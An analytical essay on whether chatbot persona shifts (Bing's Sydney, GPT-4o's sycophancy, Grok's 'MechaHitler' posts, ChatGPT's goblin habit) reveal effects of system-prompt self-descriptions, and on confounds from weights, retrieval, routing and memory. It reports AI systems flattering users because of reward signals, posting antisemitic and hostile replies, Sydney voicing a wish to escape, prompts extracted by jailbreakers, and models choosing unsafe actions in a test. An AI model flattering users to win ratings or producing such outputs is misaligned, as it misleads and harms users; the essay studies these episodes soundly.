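# Public chatbot persona shifts as evidence about self-description: confounds and remedies

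## Chatbot personas, system prompts and natural experiments

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, tested the chatbot Microsoft had just added to its Bing search engine. The replies gave the chatbot's name as Sydney and included a wish to escape the search engine and a declaration of love for Roose, as Mollman reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023). The name also appeared in hidden text that Microsoft had placed before each conversation. Earlier that month a user, Kevin Liu, had got the chatbot to print what looked like a copy of this text, and the programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted some of it on his blog, including the line "Sydney is the chat mode of Microsoft Bing Search."

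A model whose input describes it as Sydney may take on Sydney's character, including its moods, because of that description, and would have behaved differently under another one. Alternatively, the description may have supplied only the name, and the rest of the character may have come from elsewhere.

People have since asked the same question about other chatbots, usually after a persona shift. A persona shift is a noticeable change in the character that a deployed chatbot presents, such as its tone, name, claimed views or attitude to users. Text that tells a model what it is or what it is like is a self-description. If a developer changes the self-description, everything else stays fixed, and the behaviour changes, the change in behaviour is a framing effect. Keeping everything else fixed is hard because a chatbot has many parts.

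### The layers of a deployed chatbot

Every chatbot starts as a base model. In pretraining, the developer trains it on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A base model has no default character and will continue almost any text in the same style. *The many masks LLMs wear*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which a base model may follow with more quiz questions because lists of questions are common online. If the same question is laid out as a dialogue with an assistant, the model fills in the assistant's part and answers.

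Two further stages turn this into a product. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things its reward signals are meant to measure. The weight given to each signal affects the chatbot's manner as well as its accuracy, since giving more weight to what users like can make the chatbot more agreeable.

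Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning set a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and only training changes them. A product's name is a poor guide to whether its model has been retrained. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, its main ChatGPT model at the time, in roughly the model's first year, each with new training and all under the same name. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a change to the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant and again kept the name.

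The remaining layers are outside the weights. The most accessible is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's messages and usually hides from the user. In January 2023, according to Understanding AI, OpenAI changed the opening of ChatGPT's prompt from a line about an "Assistant" to one beginning "You are ChatGPT". Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes some of its prompts. However, its *System prompts* says that the published text covers only some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use other versions. Two people using Claude on the same afternoon may therefore get different prompts. Developers who use the model through its API, the interface for other programs, do not get the app's prompt.

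Retrieval fetches outside text, such as web pages or social media posts, and places it in the model's input. Other tools add the results of a calculation or the contents of a file. Retrieved text can affect a chatbot's character, because a chatbot that searches for its own name will pull in what people have been writing about it.

Memory carries material from a user's earlier chats into later ones. Within a chat, the system feeds the conversation history, including the model's own replies, back to the model for each new reply. An out-of-character reply becomes part of the text the model is continuing, which makes another more likely. Understanding AI describes how a character can drift this way over a long chat without any change by the developer. To counter this, Anthropic attaches a reminder to users' messages that helps the model keep to its instructions in long conversations. The reminder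 is mentioned in the system prompt of Claude Fable 5, which is reproduced in English in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026).

A product may also route requests to several models behind a single name. In a September 2025 statement reposted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT may switch models partway through a chat when the subject turns sensitive or emotional, and that this routing happens message by message. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, in most Claude applications Opus 4.8 handles questions flagged by the cybersecurity safeguards, and Opus 5 handles those flagged by the biology safeguards. A user who notices a sudden change of voice may therefore be reading replies from a different model.

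Output filters act last, checking what the model has written and blocking it if necessary before anyone sees it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI announced in July 2025 that it had acted to stop hate speech before its chatbot Grok posted it. A filter can make a chatbot appear to have improved even though the underlying model still generates the same text.

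A developer can change the system prompt, retrieval settings, routing rules or filters within minutes, but new weights require training. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that a new prompt can alter behaviour quickly without a full update. Memory and conversation history change as people use the product, without any action by the developer.

An overnight change in a chatbot's character can come from a new model as well as a new prompt, because a developer can train a model in advance and then swap it in. OpenAI changed both in response to an unwelcome GPT-4o update in April 2025. It edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night, and on the Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. When a prompt edit and a model swap happen a day apart, outside observers can't easily tell their effects apart.

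Companies also don't disclose enough for the public to tell whether a persona shift came from a prompt edit or from retraining. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer models through an API. Seven of them also run a consumer chatbot, and none of those seven discloses which dated version of its model the chatbot is using at a given time. A silent update, in the paper's sense, is a change to a deployed system's behaviour without a disclosure that ties it to a version and a date, so it can be a prompt edit as well as retraining.

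### Self-description, instruction, permission and topic

Suppose the system prompt did change, and nothing else. That still wouldn't settle whether self-description was responsible, because prompts contain several kinds of text. Here are some invented lines:

| Prompt line | Kind |
|---|---|
| "You are Wren, a retired ferry captain." | Self-description |
| "Be brief." | Instruction |
| "Do not avoid controversial claims." | Permission |
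| "Discuss the history of lighthouses." | Topic |
| "You are Wren, a retired ferry captain who answers in one sentence." | Mixed |

If a chatbot turns terse after "Be brief", it has followed an instruction, which can be explained without a theory of identity. A permission lifts a restriction, so the behaviour that follows may be a tendency the model already had from training. A topic brings its own vocabulary, so a chatbot discussing lighthouses will sound nautical whatever its persona. The plain ferry-captain line names no behaviour, so if the replies grow terse under it, the model has filled in how such a person would talk. A one-sentence reply under the mixed line is no evidence of this, because that line includes an instruction to reply in one sentence.

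The grammar of a statement in a system prompt doesn't reliably show whether it is a description, a permission or an order. The permission in the table is phrased as a command, while much of the Claude Fable 5 prompt phrases orders as descriptions. For example, "Claude never uses bullet points when declining a task" is in practice an instruction. Within a few lines, the passage on abusive users describes Claude as deserving respectful engagement, allows it to end the conversation, and requires it to give a warning first.

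A better test is whether a system prompt line already names the behaviour in question. If it does, it works as an instruction for that behaviour, whatever its grammar. The test is harder to apply to adjectives. "You are playful" describes a character but is also more or less an instruction to joke. A rise in jokes therefore shows little, while a change in how the model handles tax questions would be more informative.

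*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a study of how personas affect the computer programs that models write, shows how much care it takes to write a self-description that doesn't confuse the results. Its personas are short biographies with no commands about the output, and the librarian's contains nothing about engineering. But the biography of Ron, a startup engineer, includes a remark that his code tends to run short. The study treats this remark as a confound, another factor that could explain the result. If the model writes short programs as Ron, the cause could be either his character or that one sentence.

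Researchers who classify prompts have not agreed on how to categorize self-description. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), which analyses the prompts inside real applications, keeps "Profile/Role" apart from "Directive". *PromptPrism* (2025) classifies taking on a role as a kind of instruction. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) gives "AI Role & Identity" its own category but defines it as instructions about who the AI is. This disagreement matters a great deal to someone asking which line caused a persona shift, though it hardly matters to someone designing a prompt, since all the lines go into the same prompt anyway.

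Commercial prompts rarely separate self-description from instructions about behavior. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) quotes the prompt for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which opens with the self-description "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human." Soon afterwards, the prompt includes an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". A playful answer under that prompt could result partly from either line, or from OpenAI's training for the personality.

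### What makes a natural experiment

The obvious way to find a framing effect is to change the description, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. Outsiders can do this with models they have access to, but not with the hidden prompt of someone else's product. Real episodes are therefore tempting as evidence, because the developer may have run the experiment by accident.

A natural experiment is an event that changes one factor for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so investigators can estimate the factor's effect without a laboratory. The classic case comes from London in 1854, when the physician John Snow was trying to show that dirty water spread cholera. Two companies sold water in the same part of south London, often to neighbours on the same street. The Lambeth company had moved its intake up the Thames in 1852, above the city's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall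 company still drew from the dirty stretch. Snow traced the cholera deaths from the first seven weeks of the epidemic house by house. He found 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, compared with 37 per 10,000 supplied by Lambeth.

The large gap is only part of what makes the case good. Lambeth did not move its pipe in response to the 1854 outbreak. Most households had not chosen their supplier with cholera in mind, and many did not know which one they had. Both companies served rich and poor, healthy and sick, so the main difference was the water.

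The same numbers would be much weaker evidence if the circumstances had been slightly different. If careful, well-off families had switched to Lambeth because they had heard its water was cleaner, the comparison could not separate the effect of the water from that of wealth. If Lambeth had moved its intake in the middle of an outbreak because its customers were dying, deaths might have fallen afterwards because the outbreak was ending anyway.

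Unlike the Lambeth water company, developers often change a chatbot because of how it has been behaving. They may edit a prompt after a week of complaints or when they launch a new model, and other changes can happen at the same time. There is also often no comparison group like the Southwark and Vauxhall customers, since an update usually ends up reaching everybody. OpenAI does test candidate models on a small number of users before launch, which is a proper comparison, but it tests the whole update rather than each change separately.

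### Four episodes

Four episodes are the best-known candidates for this kind of reading.

- In February 2023 Bing's chatbot called itself Sydney and produced hostile or lovelorn messages to some of its early users.
- On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o conspicuously sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses, and on 28 April it began to withdraw it.
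- On 8 July 2025 Grok, which answers users publicly on the social network X, was calling itself "MechaHitler", as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recounted, and posting antisemitic remarks.
- Between the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's models developed a habit of putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, with use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT up 175% after that launch by OpenAI's count.

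## The argument from a persona shift to an effect of self-description

The usual reading of such an episode fits in one sentence: the developer changed the prompt, and the chatbot turned into someone else. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* is a typical example. After quoting two lines that xAI had added to Grok's system prompt, the article concludes that they "seemed to set it off towards being MechaHitler." For an episode to reveal an effect of self-description, four things have to be true:

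1. The self-description changed, and observers know the old and new wording.
2. Nothing else that affects the behaviour changed at the same time.
3. The behaviour became more frequent, and not just more visible.
4. The change came through the model's picture of itself, and not through obeying an instruction.

The model's "picture of itself" means whatever it has inferred from its input about the character whose lines it is producing. This need not involve any inner experience.

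A persona shift can't be attributed to a change in self-description unless we know that the self-description changed. Outsiders often infer a prompt edit from the behaviour they want to explain. When Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May 2025, the researcher Matthew Guzdial suspected the prompt. In 404 Media's *why did grok start talking about white genocide*, he said that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer. xAI later blamed an unauthorized prompt modification, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, which supports his guess. But the guess concerned only where the change was made, and attributing the shift to self-description also requires knowing what the new text said.

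If something else changed along with the chatbot's self-description, the before-and-after difference reflects the combined effect of all the changes. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), a study of user reviews of the Character AI app, points out that a new release may bring a different model, different features and a different interface. The same problem arose with Grok in July 2025, when one of the experts Engadget interviewed thought the training data might be responsible but couldn't be sure without knowing what was in it.

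If only visibility changed, there is no new behaviour to explain. Suppose a chatbot gives one bizarre reply in every 100,000 chats. At a million chats a day, it gives ten bizarre replies, which may pass unnoticed. After a big launch brings 50 million chats a day, it gives 500, and social media fills with screenshots although the rate hasn't changed.

If the model was obeying an instruction, the episode confirms only that models follow instructions. An instruction can change a model's behaviour greatly without telling the model what it is. *History Anchors* (2026) gave models 100 scenarios in which the earlier steps had been harmful, then let them choose the next step. Four leading models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never chose an unsafe action under a neutral system prompt. With one extra sentence asking them to stay consistent with the earlier behaviour, they chose one 91% to 98% of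 the time.

The Grok lines that Techdirt quoted have the same problem. One was an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and the other was permission to make politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Techdirt may be right that these lines mattered, but it wasn't arguing about self-description. Anyone who uses the episode to make that argument has to explain why these lines are evidence about the effect of describing an identity.

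### The observed difference and the framing effect

Some notation makes the gap easier to see. Let Y(w, p, c, u) be the rate of a behaviour, such as the share of replies that are hostile, when the model has weights w, the system prompt is p, the retrieved context is c and the users are u. With 0 for before and 1 for after, an observer who measured the behaviour properly would have:

**Observed difference** = Y(w₁, p₁, c₁, u₁) − Y(w₀, p₀, c₀, u₀)

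Now split the prompt into its self-description d and the rest of its text r. The framing effect is:

**Framing effect** = Y(w, (d₁, r), c, u) − Y(w, (d₀, r), c, u)

Only d differs between the two sides. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) made roughly this kind of change by replacing the identity in the opening line of ChatGPT's prompt, so that a model was given "You are Gemini Flash, a large language model trained by Google."

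The two quantities are equal if the weights, context, users and remaining prompt text all stayed the same, or if the effects of their changes cancelled out. Even then, the formula does not identify the mechanism. If the new d is "You are a rude assistant", the difference will probably be large, and simple obedience to that instruction would explain it.

Users complicate the argument because a prompt can change what they do. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the chatbot platform Agnes AI in which 9,586 new users were randomly given either a warm persona or a terse one on the same underlying model. Over 18 days, the warm group had 24.2% more rounds of chat. Longer chats give a persona more room to drift, so a new prompt could raise the rate of odd behaviour partly by keeping people talking. A developer deciding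 whether to ship a prompt should count this effect, but someone asking how a model responds to a description should hold the conversations fixed.

### Interaction between prompt and weights

Here is an invented example. A developer ships a new system prompt and newly trained weights on the same day, and the rate of hostile replies goes from 1% to 12%. Suppose someone could also have tested the two combinations that never went live:

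| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Old weights** | 1% | 2% |
| **New weights** | 3% | 12% |

The prompt added 1 percentage point with the old weights and 9 with the new ones. Both are correct measures of its effect, but the public saw only the 1% and the 12% and can't work out either measure from them.

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) measures it by subtracting the effect of each factor alone from the effect of both together. In the example, the joint effect is 11 points, the prompt alone adds 1 and the weights alone add 2, so 8 points appear only when the two are combined.

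The tutorial's real example is lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. On the additive scale, the two together raised the risk by about 3 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. On the ratio scale, their combined effect was smaller than the product of the separate effects, because smoking multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos by 6.1, but both together multiplied it by 41 rather than 52. So a claim that two causes "amplify each other" needs to specify a scale. The chatbot example shows amplification on both scales, since the new prompt doubles the rate under the old weights and quadruples it under the new ones.

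Prompts and weights are likely to interact, because a description is short and most of what a model does with it has to come from training. For example, *alignment fine tuning is character writing* found that a brief description was not enough for a model to play an original fictional character well, though it can supplement what a model already knows about someone like Batman. Putting the whole story in the prompt worked much better. In *History Anchors*, the effect of the extra sentence also depended on the model. It added more than 90 percentage points to the rate of unsafe actions in the four models that started from zero, but could add at most 24 in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which already chose unsafe actions 76% of the time under the neutral prompt.

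The question of what share of the 11 points is due to the prompt may have no answer. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that such questions have none when causes interact. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006) illustrates this with two men laying bricks. If each man lays bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one man only makes mortar and his partner only sets bricks in it, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick in the wall doesn't tell us how much of the wall each man built.

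A question about the effect of a specific change does have an answer. In the example, restoring the old prompt would bring the rate down from 12% to 3%, and restoring the old weights would bring it down to 2%. This can mislead anyone reading a post-mortem. A company that reverts the prompt will see most of the problem disappear and may well announce that the prompt caused it. If it had reverted the weights first, it would have had equally good grounds for blaming the training.

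### Why developers' changes are not as good as random

*Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* (de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions that make it plausible that a change was as good as random. The outcome must not have caused the change, and whatever determined the change must be independent of the outcome's other causes. De Vocht and colleagues treat plausibility as a matter of degree and say that judging it takes detailed knowledge of how and why the change was made.

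Prompt edits tend to do badly on the first condition. The Decoder describes the history of Grok's prompt as a string of fixes to answers that Musk and his fans found too "woke", so in that case the behaviour caused the edits. An edit made when complaints peak will also tend to look more effective than it is, as would moving a water pipe at the height of an outbreak.

Launches violate the second condition because the new model and prompt arrive along with journalists and users who want to see what the chatbot will say. Public policy research has the same problem. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* notes that highly publicized incidents often prompt several reforms at about the same time, and that analyzing only the affected group then cannot isolate the effect of any one reform.

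In *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) prefer a broad definition of a natural experiment that doesn't require near-randomness. It includes any event outside the researcher's control that exposes some people and not others, or some more than others. Under that definition, a staggered rollout of a prompt could qualify even if the developer chose who got it first. But the broader definition doesn't remove the confounds, and an overnight change for every user doesn't divide the population at all.

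### What a control group, a time series and a reversal would add

A control group shows what would have happened anyway. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* describes a programme in which respected doctors encouraged colleagues to use better drugs for heart attacks. Prescribing improved, but it also improved in control hospitals that had no programme. Without a control group, the programme would have seemed to cause a change that was already happening.

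The closest thing to a control group for a chatbot may be people who access the same model another way. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, repeatedly asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In late October and early November 2025, scores from Grok 4's website varied widely and averaged 33. By the second week of November, they had settled at around 71. Scores from the API averaged 24.8 in both periods.

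This is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison alone. A change to weights shared by both routes should have changed the API scores too, so the cause is probably specific to the website. Musk had reposted a claim about an update to Grok's system prompts on 7 November, between the two rounds of testing. But xAI published no documentation, and a change in retrieval or routing would also fit the scores. The website and the API may even have been running different weights under the same model name.

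An interrupted time series compares a group with its own past. Researchers measure an outcome many times, estimate its trend, and check whether it departs from that trend after a known date. The tutorial by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, works through Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of hospital data, it estimates that admissions for acute coronary events fell 11% relative to the existing trend. The design handles slow changes such as an ageing population well, but has difficulty separating an intervention's effect from that of another event in the same month, so the tutorial recommends adding a control series in such cases.

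To do this for a chatbot, somebody would have to ask it the same questions every day, starting well before anyone knew there would be an episode. They would also need the date of the change, which is not published when an update is silent. Even a known launch date may not be enough. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studies a platform that tested its AI writing feature before the full launch. The paper uses the start of testing as its cutoff because, without information on how the tested version differed from the launched one, it could not have interpreted a shift between testing and launch.

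A reversal removes the change after it has been made. *False Dichotomies and Health Policy Research Designs* describes how New Hampshire limited poor, chronically ill patients in its Medicaid programme to three reimbursed drugs. Their use of medication immediately fell by half. About a year later, the state replaced the limit with a one-dollar charge per prescription, and use rose to just below its old level. To produce this pattern by coincidence, something else would have had to lower use when the limit began and raise it when the limit ended.

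Chatbot developers often reverse changes, but rarely one at a time. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on the Tuesday of the MechaHitler posts and, as NPR reported, announced its block on hate speech that same night. If the posts then stopped, either measure could have stopped them. Reversing the prompt change alone would still measure the prompt's effect only with the current weights, which in the invented example is the 9 points, not the 1.

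### The descriptions deployed and the claim about danger

An episode that passed all these tests could still test the wrong description. The methodologist Thad Dunning, whose framework de Vocht and colleagues summarize, judges a natural experiment partly by the relevance of its treatment, meaning whether what changed is what people want to know about. People who bring up Sydney or MechaHitler often want to know whether calling a model dangerous makes it hostile. The episodes are direct evidence on that question only if somebody had called the model dangerous.

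The best-known prompt lines don't do this. The Sydney line that Willison posted describes Sydney as the chat mode of a search engine. The disputed Grok lines are about media bias and political incorrectness. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* reports extracting ChatGPT's prompt for GPT-4o in July 2025, a few months after the sycophancy episode. That prompt opened by describing the model as "a large language model trained by OpenAI". The "Nerdy" prompt in the goblin case describes a playful and wise mentor. These are extracts, some obtained by getting a chatbot to recite its instructions, so they can't rule out a warning elsewhere in the prompts.

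If there was no such warning, the episodes don't test the danger claim through the system prompt. Sydney's hostility then doesn't support the claim, and the lack of hostility in other chatbots doesn't count against it. An episode might still support the broader idea that self-descriptions affect behavior. But even if a model described as a playful mentor jokes more, it takes a separate argument to conclude that a model described as dangerous becomes hostile.

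Such a label could also arrive through retrieval, since a chatbot that looks itself up may find articles calling it unhinged. xAI gave a related explanation for one of Grok 4's problems, saying that the model, when asked for its surname, searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the notation above, retrieval changes c but not p. The Grok 4 example also shows only that a model picked up a name, not that a warning made it hostile.

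Laboratory work gets closer to the right treatment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tests models under a range of system prompts, one of which is "You are a malicious, evil assistant." But that prompt names the behaviour it might produce, so it is also an instruction to behave badly. A better test of the danger claim would use a prompt like "Experts consider you one of the most dangerous AI systems ever built", which gives the model a reputation without telling it how to act, and then look for hostility in ordinary conversations.

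*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested a related idea by training small language models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Each model then had to choose between a good and a bad action as an AI assistant. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI brought this down to 31%, and adding stories of well-behaved AI brought it down to 9%.

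Adding stories of badly behaved AI raised the figure only to 51%. It did not rise on questions for which the researchers had written no matching stories, and after further training, the model trained on the stories did better than the one trained on ordinary web text. So what people write about AI can affect a model's behaviour, but the evidence that extra warnings make it worse is fairly weak. The experiment also changed the model's weights, which a system prompt calling a finished model dangerous does not do.

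### The case for using the episodes anyway

The episodes are still useful, mainly because they are realistic. Craig and colleagues value natural experiments for showing how interventions work under real conditions, including their unintended outcomes. A laboratory test of a persona may use short, simple conversations and a bare model. Sydney and Grok had search, long chats and users trying to provoke them, and a framing effect that depends on those conditions could easily be absent in the laboratory.

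The scale of public use also helps expose rare behaviours. A behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations will probably never appear in a test of a few thousand, but it will occur repeatedly in a popular product. One authenticated transcript is enough to show that a deployed system can do something, though not how often or why it does it.

A large, abrupt persona shift rules out some explanations, but not other causes that act suddenly. A chatbot praising Hitler in public has clearly departed from its normal conduct, and a gradual shift in who uses the product can't plausibly explain an overnight change. But a model swap takes effect at once, a meme can enter the search results within hours, and a single added instruction took the models in *History Anchors* from 0% to over 90%. In the invented example, the jump from 1% to 12% would be far too big for chance in any large sample,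 but the prompt's contribution would still be unknown.

A realistic study can also be controlled. The Agnes AI trial ran on a live product with thousands of real users, and Li and colleagues assigned the personas at random, so they could attribute the extra chatting to the prompts. But they couldn't attribute it to self-description, because the warm prompt combined the line "You are the embodiment of high-EQ communication" with instructions to acknowledge users' feelings before answering and to ask how they felt the conversation was going.

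## When weights, prompts and memory change together

Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer changed anything else along with a chatbot's self-description. However, OpenAI has explained two persona shifts in some detail: GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 and the mentions of goblins that began later that year. In both cases OpenAI had retrained the model, although the prompt at first seemed enough to explain the shift.

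### GPT-4o and the user's vibe

OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update of 24 and 25 April 2025, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It patched the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old model the next day.

The day after the patch, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI blamed the prompt, writing that the company had "launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Willison then compared the two prompts in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, using copies that a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from the chatbot. The old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe", while the new one instructed it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

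Willison later added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that the "vibe" phrase in the leaked system message did not cause the chatbot's fawning. An employee had blamed the system message, and the phrase could plausibly have had that effect, but other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was a temporary workaround while the company restored the old model.

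If the line was already there before 24 April, it can't explain on its own why the behaviour changed that week. It may still have contributed, because an instruction to match the user's mood might affect a model trained to please much more than one trained to be candid. OpenAI has published no test that rules this out. McLaughlin may also have meant another part of the system message.

Even if the line had been the cause, the episode would not have been evidence about self-description, because the line is an instruction to match the user's tone.

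### Changes that looked harmless one at a time

OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The fuller account of 2 May 2025 described several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, that OpenAI had tested separately and then merged into one model. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

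Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose training gives each reply two scores out of 10, one for accuracy and one for how much users like it. An honest reply gets 8 for accuracy and 5 for likeability, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 8.

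| Weight on likeability | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 6 |
| 25% | 7.25 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7 |

Now suppose two teams each propose a change that adds 25 percentage points to the weight on likeability. With either change alone, the honest reply still scores higher than the flattering one, so both changes pass their tests. With both in place, the flattering reply scores higher, and training makes flattery more common. Removing either change would fix the problem, so it makes little sense to ask which one was responsible.

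Memory is a further confound because it differs between users. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Two people could therefore have sent the same message to the same model on the same day and received different amounts of flattery. Someone comparing their screenshots might have attributed the difference to a prompt edit.

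In OpenAI's usual pre-launch test, the small group of users who got the new model seemed to like it. But the metrics included thumbs-up ratings, which the model had also been trained to earn and which flattery would tend to raise. No launch test tracked sycophancy, so comparing these users with others was little help in detecting that change. OpenAI launched the model even though some of its expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

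### Why the repair does not identify the cause

OpenAI changed the prompt before it changed the weights back, which looks like a chance to separate the two. The sequence was roughly this:

| Period in 2025 | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Old | Reportedly already had the "vibe" line |
| 24 to 27 April | New, reaching all users by the 25th | Had the "vibe" line |
| Night of 27 April | New | Patched |
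| From 28 April, for about 24 hours | Old gradually replacing new | Presumably still patched |
| After the rollback | Old | Not disclosed |

As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, only the prompt changed between the second and third rows. If someone had asked ChatGPT the same few thousand questions on Sunday afternoon and again between the patch and the rollback, the difference in its answers would have been a fair estimate of the patch's effect on the new model. OpenAI said it made the patch to reduce much of the harm quickly, but it published no rates from before or after.

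The window was also short, and during the rollback some users had the old model while others still had the new one. If a user found ChatGPT more sober on Tuesday than on Sunday, the cause could have been the patch, the old weights or both.

The patch, which McLaughlin called an "antidote", removed the instruction to match the user's vibe and added one not to flatter. The added instruction would be expected to reduce flattery whatever had caused it, so a successful patch would not have shown that the old prompt was at fault.

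For its longer-term fixes, too, OpenAI said it would refine both its training techniques and its system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. If later versions flattered people less, we can't tell whether the training, the prompts or both were responsible.

### The goblins and the Nerdy prompt

The goblins are a better candidate for a framing effect. The prompt for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality does contain a self-description, the line about a nerdy, playful and wise mentor. The passages OpenAI published don't mention goblins, so if a model given that prompt starts talking about them, it seems to have inferred how such a mentor would talk.

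Boing Boing's *ChatGPT goblin infestation explained* (2026) called the persona text "significantly responsible". OpenAI made the weaker claim that the prompt "partially explained the quirkiness". Its audit gives some idea of how much the prompt explained.

OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so the company looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included. The company found that use of "goblin" had risen 175% and use of "gremlin" 52%. These figures have no baseline, so a 175% rise could mean going from 4 replies in a million to 11. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

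The rise was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI argued from this that the goblins were not simply an internet trend, because a trend would have spread more evenly. That seems right, but users choose the Nerdy personality, and people who want a nerdy mentor may well ask more questions about fantasy games. The 78-fold gap therefore combines the effect of the prompt with differences between users. It also reflects whatever the model had learned in training to do under that prompt.

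A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt. Some must have appeared in ordinary answers about folklore or games, but the prompt can't have directly caused any of them.

### What the training did

OpenAI next looked at reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score outputs with these words higher.

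A reward for fantasy topics can't explain the result, because each comparison was within a task. But the figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the bonus was. It also doesn't show whether the reward favoured goblins themselves or playful writing that happened to contain them. This distinction hardly matters for the final behaviour, because a model that wrote about goblins would tend to get more reward either way.

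This explained why the model mentioned goblins under the Nerdy prompt but not elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

"Relative proportion" is important here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shares of replies with a goblin were:

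| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| **With the Nerdy prompt** | 1% | 4% |
| **Without it** | 0.01% | 0.04% |

Training quadrupled the rate in both rows, and the prompt multiplied it by 100 in both columns. On the ratio scale, then, the two factors do not interact, and each has a clear effect of its own. In percentage points they do interact, since training added 3 points with the prompt and only 0.03 without it, so Nerdy users would have seen goblins often and most other users would not have noticed them.

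This is the most useful comparison in the audit because it varies the prompt and the training separately. It suggests that people who blamed either one were partly right, since the prompt explains why goblins were so concentrated among Nerdy users and the training explains why they became more common over time.

This account fits what happened after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI attributes the decline to the retirement. The audit's figures imply that goblin mentions across ChatGPT would have fallen by about two-thirds if Nerdy users had moved to other personalities and kept asking the same things.

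GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did after OpenAI retired that personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. The Nerdy description was clearly not necessary for the habit by then.

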